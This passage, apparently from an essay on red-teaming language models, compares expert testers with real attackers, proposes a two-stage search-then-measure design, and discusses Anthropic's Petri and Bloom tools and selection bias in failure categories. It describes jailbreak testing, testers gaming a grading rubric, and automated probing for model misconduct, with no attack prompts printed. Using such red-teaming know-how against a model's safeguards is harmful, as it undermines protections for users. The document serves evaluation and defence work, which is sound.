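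The argument is right that expert testers and attackers both revise a prompt after it fails, which a fixed list doesn't allow. But the distributions of their prompts match only if testers also share the attackers' goals and conditions, two of the three things that Chouldechova and colleagues require a threat model to specify. There are several reasons to doubt that testers share them.

Attackers vary widely in skill. Suppose 90% of real attacks come from beginners who copy prompts from a forum and succeed 1% of the time, and the other 10% come from experts who succeed 20% of the time. The failure rate across all real attacks is then 2.9%. A red team of experts would report 20%, and a red team of beginners would report 1%.

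Testers and attackers also differ in how much time they spend. A tester may have half an hour or two weeks, while an attacker may give up after three attempts or continue for months. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers ask whether testers' resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary". They also found that some experts test versions of a model without its safeguards, an advantage that someone attacking the finished product doesn't have.

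Testers may also have different motives from real attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants tried to get past a system that blocks harmful answers. They mainly exploited the rubric used to grade their results instead of circumventing the defences, whereas a real attacker would gain nothing from a good grade on a useless answer.

Finally, there are far more potential attackers than testers. If only one person in 10,000 would think of a given trick, a team of 20 testers has about a 0.2% chance of including such a person. Among 100,000 attackers, about ten would think of it, and any of them could publish it.

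Some of these differences raise the red team's rate and others lower it, but we can't assume they cancel out. Microsoft's AI red-teaming considers ordinary users as well as malicious adversaries, because ordinary users can also get harmful content from a system.

A developer could test the resemblance by comparing its red team's attempts with attacks found in its logs after release. The two sets should have similar mixes of goals, techniques and languages, and a similar number of attempts per goal. The developer would also need to check that success rates match for each kind of attack, because experts and attackers may word the same kind differently. The most convincing evidence would be a forecast of real attacks' success rate that the red team registered before release and the developer later found to be accurate. The logged attacks would not include any that went undetected, so the developer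 would need to judge a random sample of unflagged traffic to estimate how many were missed.

Some claims depend less on how closely testers resemble attackers. If testers with an ordinary account break a system in 20 hours, attackers with similar skills probably can too, regardless of how many attackers have those skills.

### Search first, then measure

A developer can use free choice to find failures and random sampling to measure them. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends starting with open-ended red-teaming, listing the harms it uncovers, and then measuring them systematically. It warns against taking individual examples as "a metric for the pervasiveness of that harm". At Microsoft, the red team passes each issue it finds to a separate measurement team.

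A full two-stage programme would work like this:

1. Red-teamers search freely and log every attempt.
2. Analysts sort the confirmed failures into kinds. They write a rule that assigns any prompt to a kind, or to "none of these", without looking at the response.
3. They fix the rule, the judge and the model version, and choose a sampling frame, such as a usage log or a prompt generator.
4. A computer draws new prompts at random from each group, including "none of these".
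5. Analysts weight each group's failure rate by its share of the target population.

The first stage should report what the testers found and how much effort it took. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses several suitable measures, none of which is a failure rate: the number of distinct confirmed failures per unit of time, how many threat categories they cover, how severe they are, how reliably they recur, and how much they differ from known attacks.

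With an automated search, testers can also estimate how much is left to find. *STADS* (2018) does this for fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It treats each new path through the program as a new species and estimates the chance that the next input will discover one. This chance is an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new vulnerability. In one run it was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours, so the next new path would take about 50 million more inputs. To use this method on a chat system, testers would first have to define what counts as a species of response. The limit would also apply only to further inputs from the same generator, so it would not carry over to human testers, who keep changing their approach.

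The second stage can report a rate, but only for its stated frame. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated version of the two stages at Anthropic. One tool, Petri, explores a model's behaviour and finds examples of misconduct. Another, Bloom, then generates many scenarios around one kind of behaviour and reports the share that a judge scores at least 7 out of 10 for that behaviour. The published tests used three sets of 100 scenarios for each model and behaviour.

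Bloom's results depend on its settings. In one experiment, the researchers used system prompts to give models unusual habits, then checked whether Bloom could tell them from normal models. For one habit, the average scores of the altered and normal models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and by about 6 when other models did. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise always citing a result with the settings that produced it. Bloom also designs its scenarios to bring out the behaviour being tested, so its rates don't measure how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

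### Categories chosen because they failed

The first stage can bias the second, most obviously if analysts reuse the search results. Suppose a red team tries 50 prompts in each of 50 categories, and the true failure rate is 2% in all of them. By luck, the five categories with the most failures will show an average rate of about 6%. If the analysts pick those five and report those rates, they will overstate the failure rate threefold. New random prompts from the same five categories would give an average of about 2%.

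Analysts can also define a category too narrowly. Hamlet and Taylor borrow the cartoonist Walt Kelly's image of an archer who shoots first and then paints the target where the arrow lands. A category defined as "prompts resembling the twelve that worked" will probably have a high failure rate, which may be correct for that category but much too high for role-play prompts in general. A rule that depends on the response, such as "role-play that the model goes along with", is worse because it partly selects the failures.

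Measuring only the categories where the search found failures would underestimate the overall failure rate, much as Neyman warned about dropping groups that look unpromising. Sampling the "none of these" group avoids this, and any failures found there give the red team new leads.

Categories also "put themselves out of business", as Hamlet and Taylor write, once developers fix the failures behind them. This may have happened with some of OpenAI's difficult prompts. The old prompts can still show whether a fixed failure has returned, but finding a new version's weaknesses requires a new search.

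| Purpose | Design | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Find failures | Free search by skilled people or automated attackers | These failures exist, and finding them took this much effort |
| Compare two systems | The same prompts, or random draws from the same frame, with equal attempts and a judge checked on both systems | One system fails less often on this list or frame, within a stated margin |
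| Estimate a failure rate | Random sample from a stated frame, with known inclusion probabilities | This share of the frame fails, within a stated margin |
| Bound a rare failure rate | Simple random sample of *n* prompts with no failures | The rate in this frame is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence |
| Look for a failure too rare to sample | Independent searches by a team tested on models with and without the weakness | A team with these known success rates found nothing |
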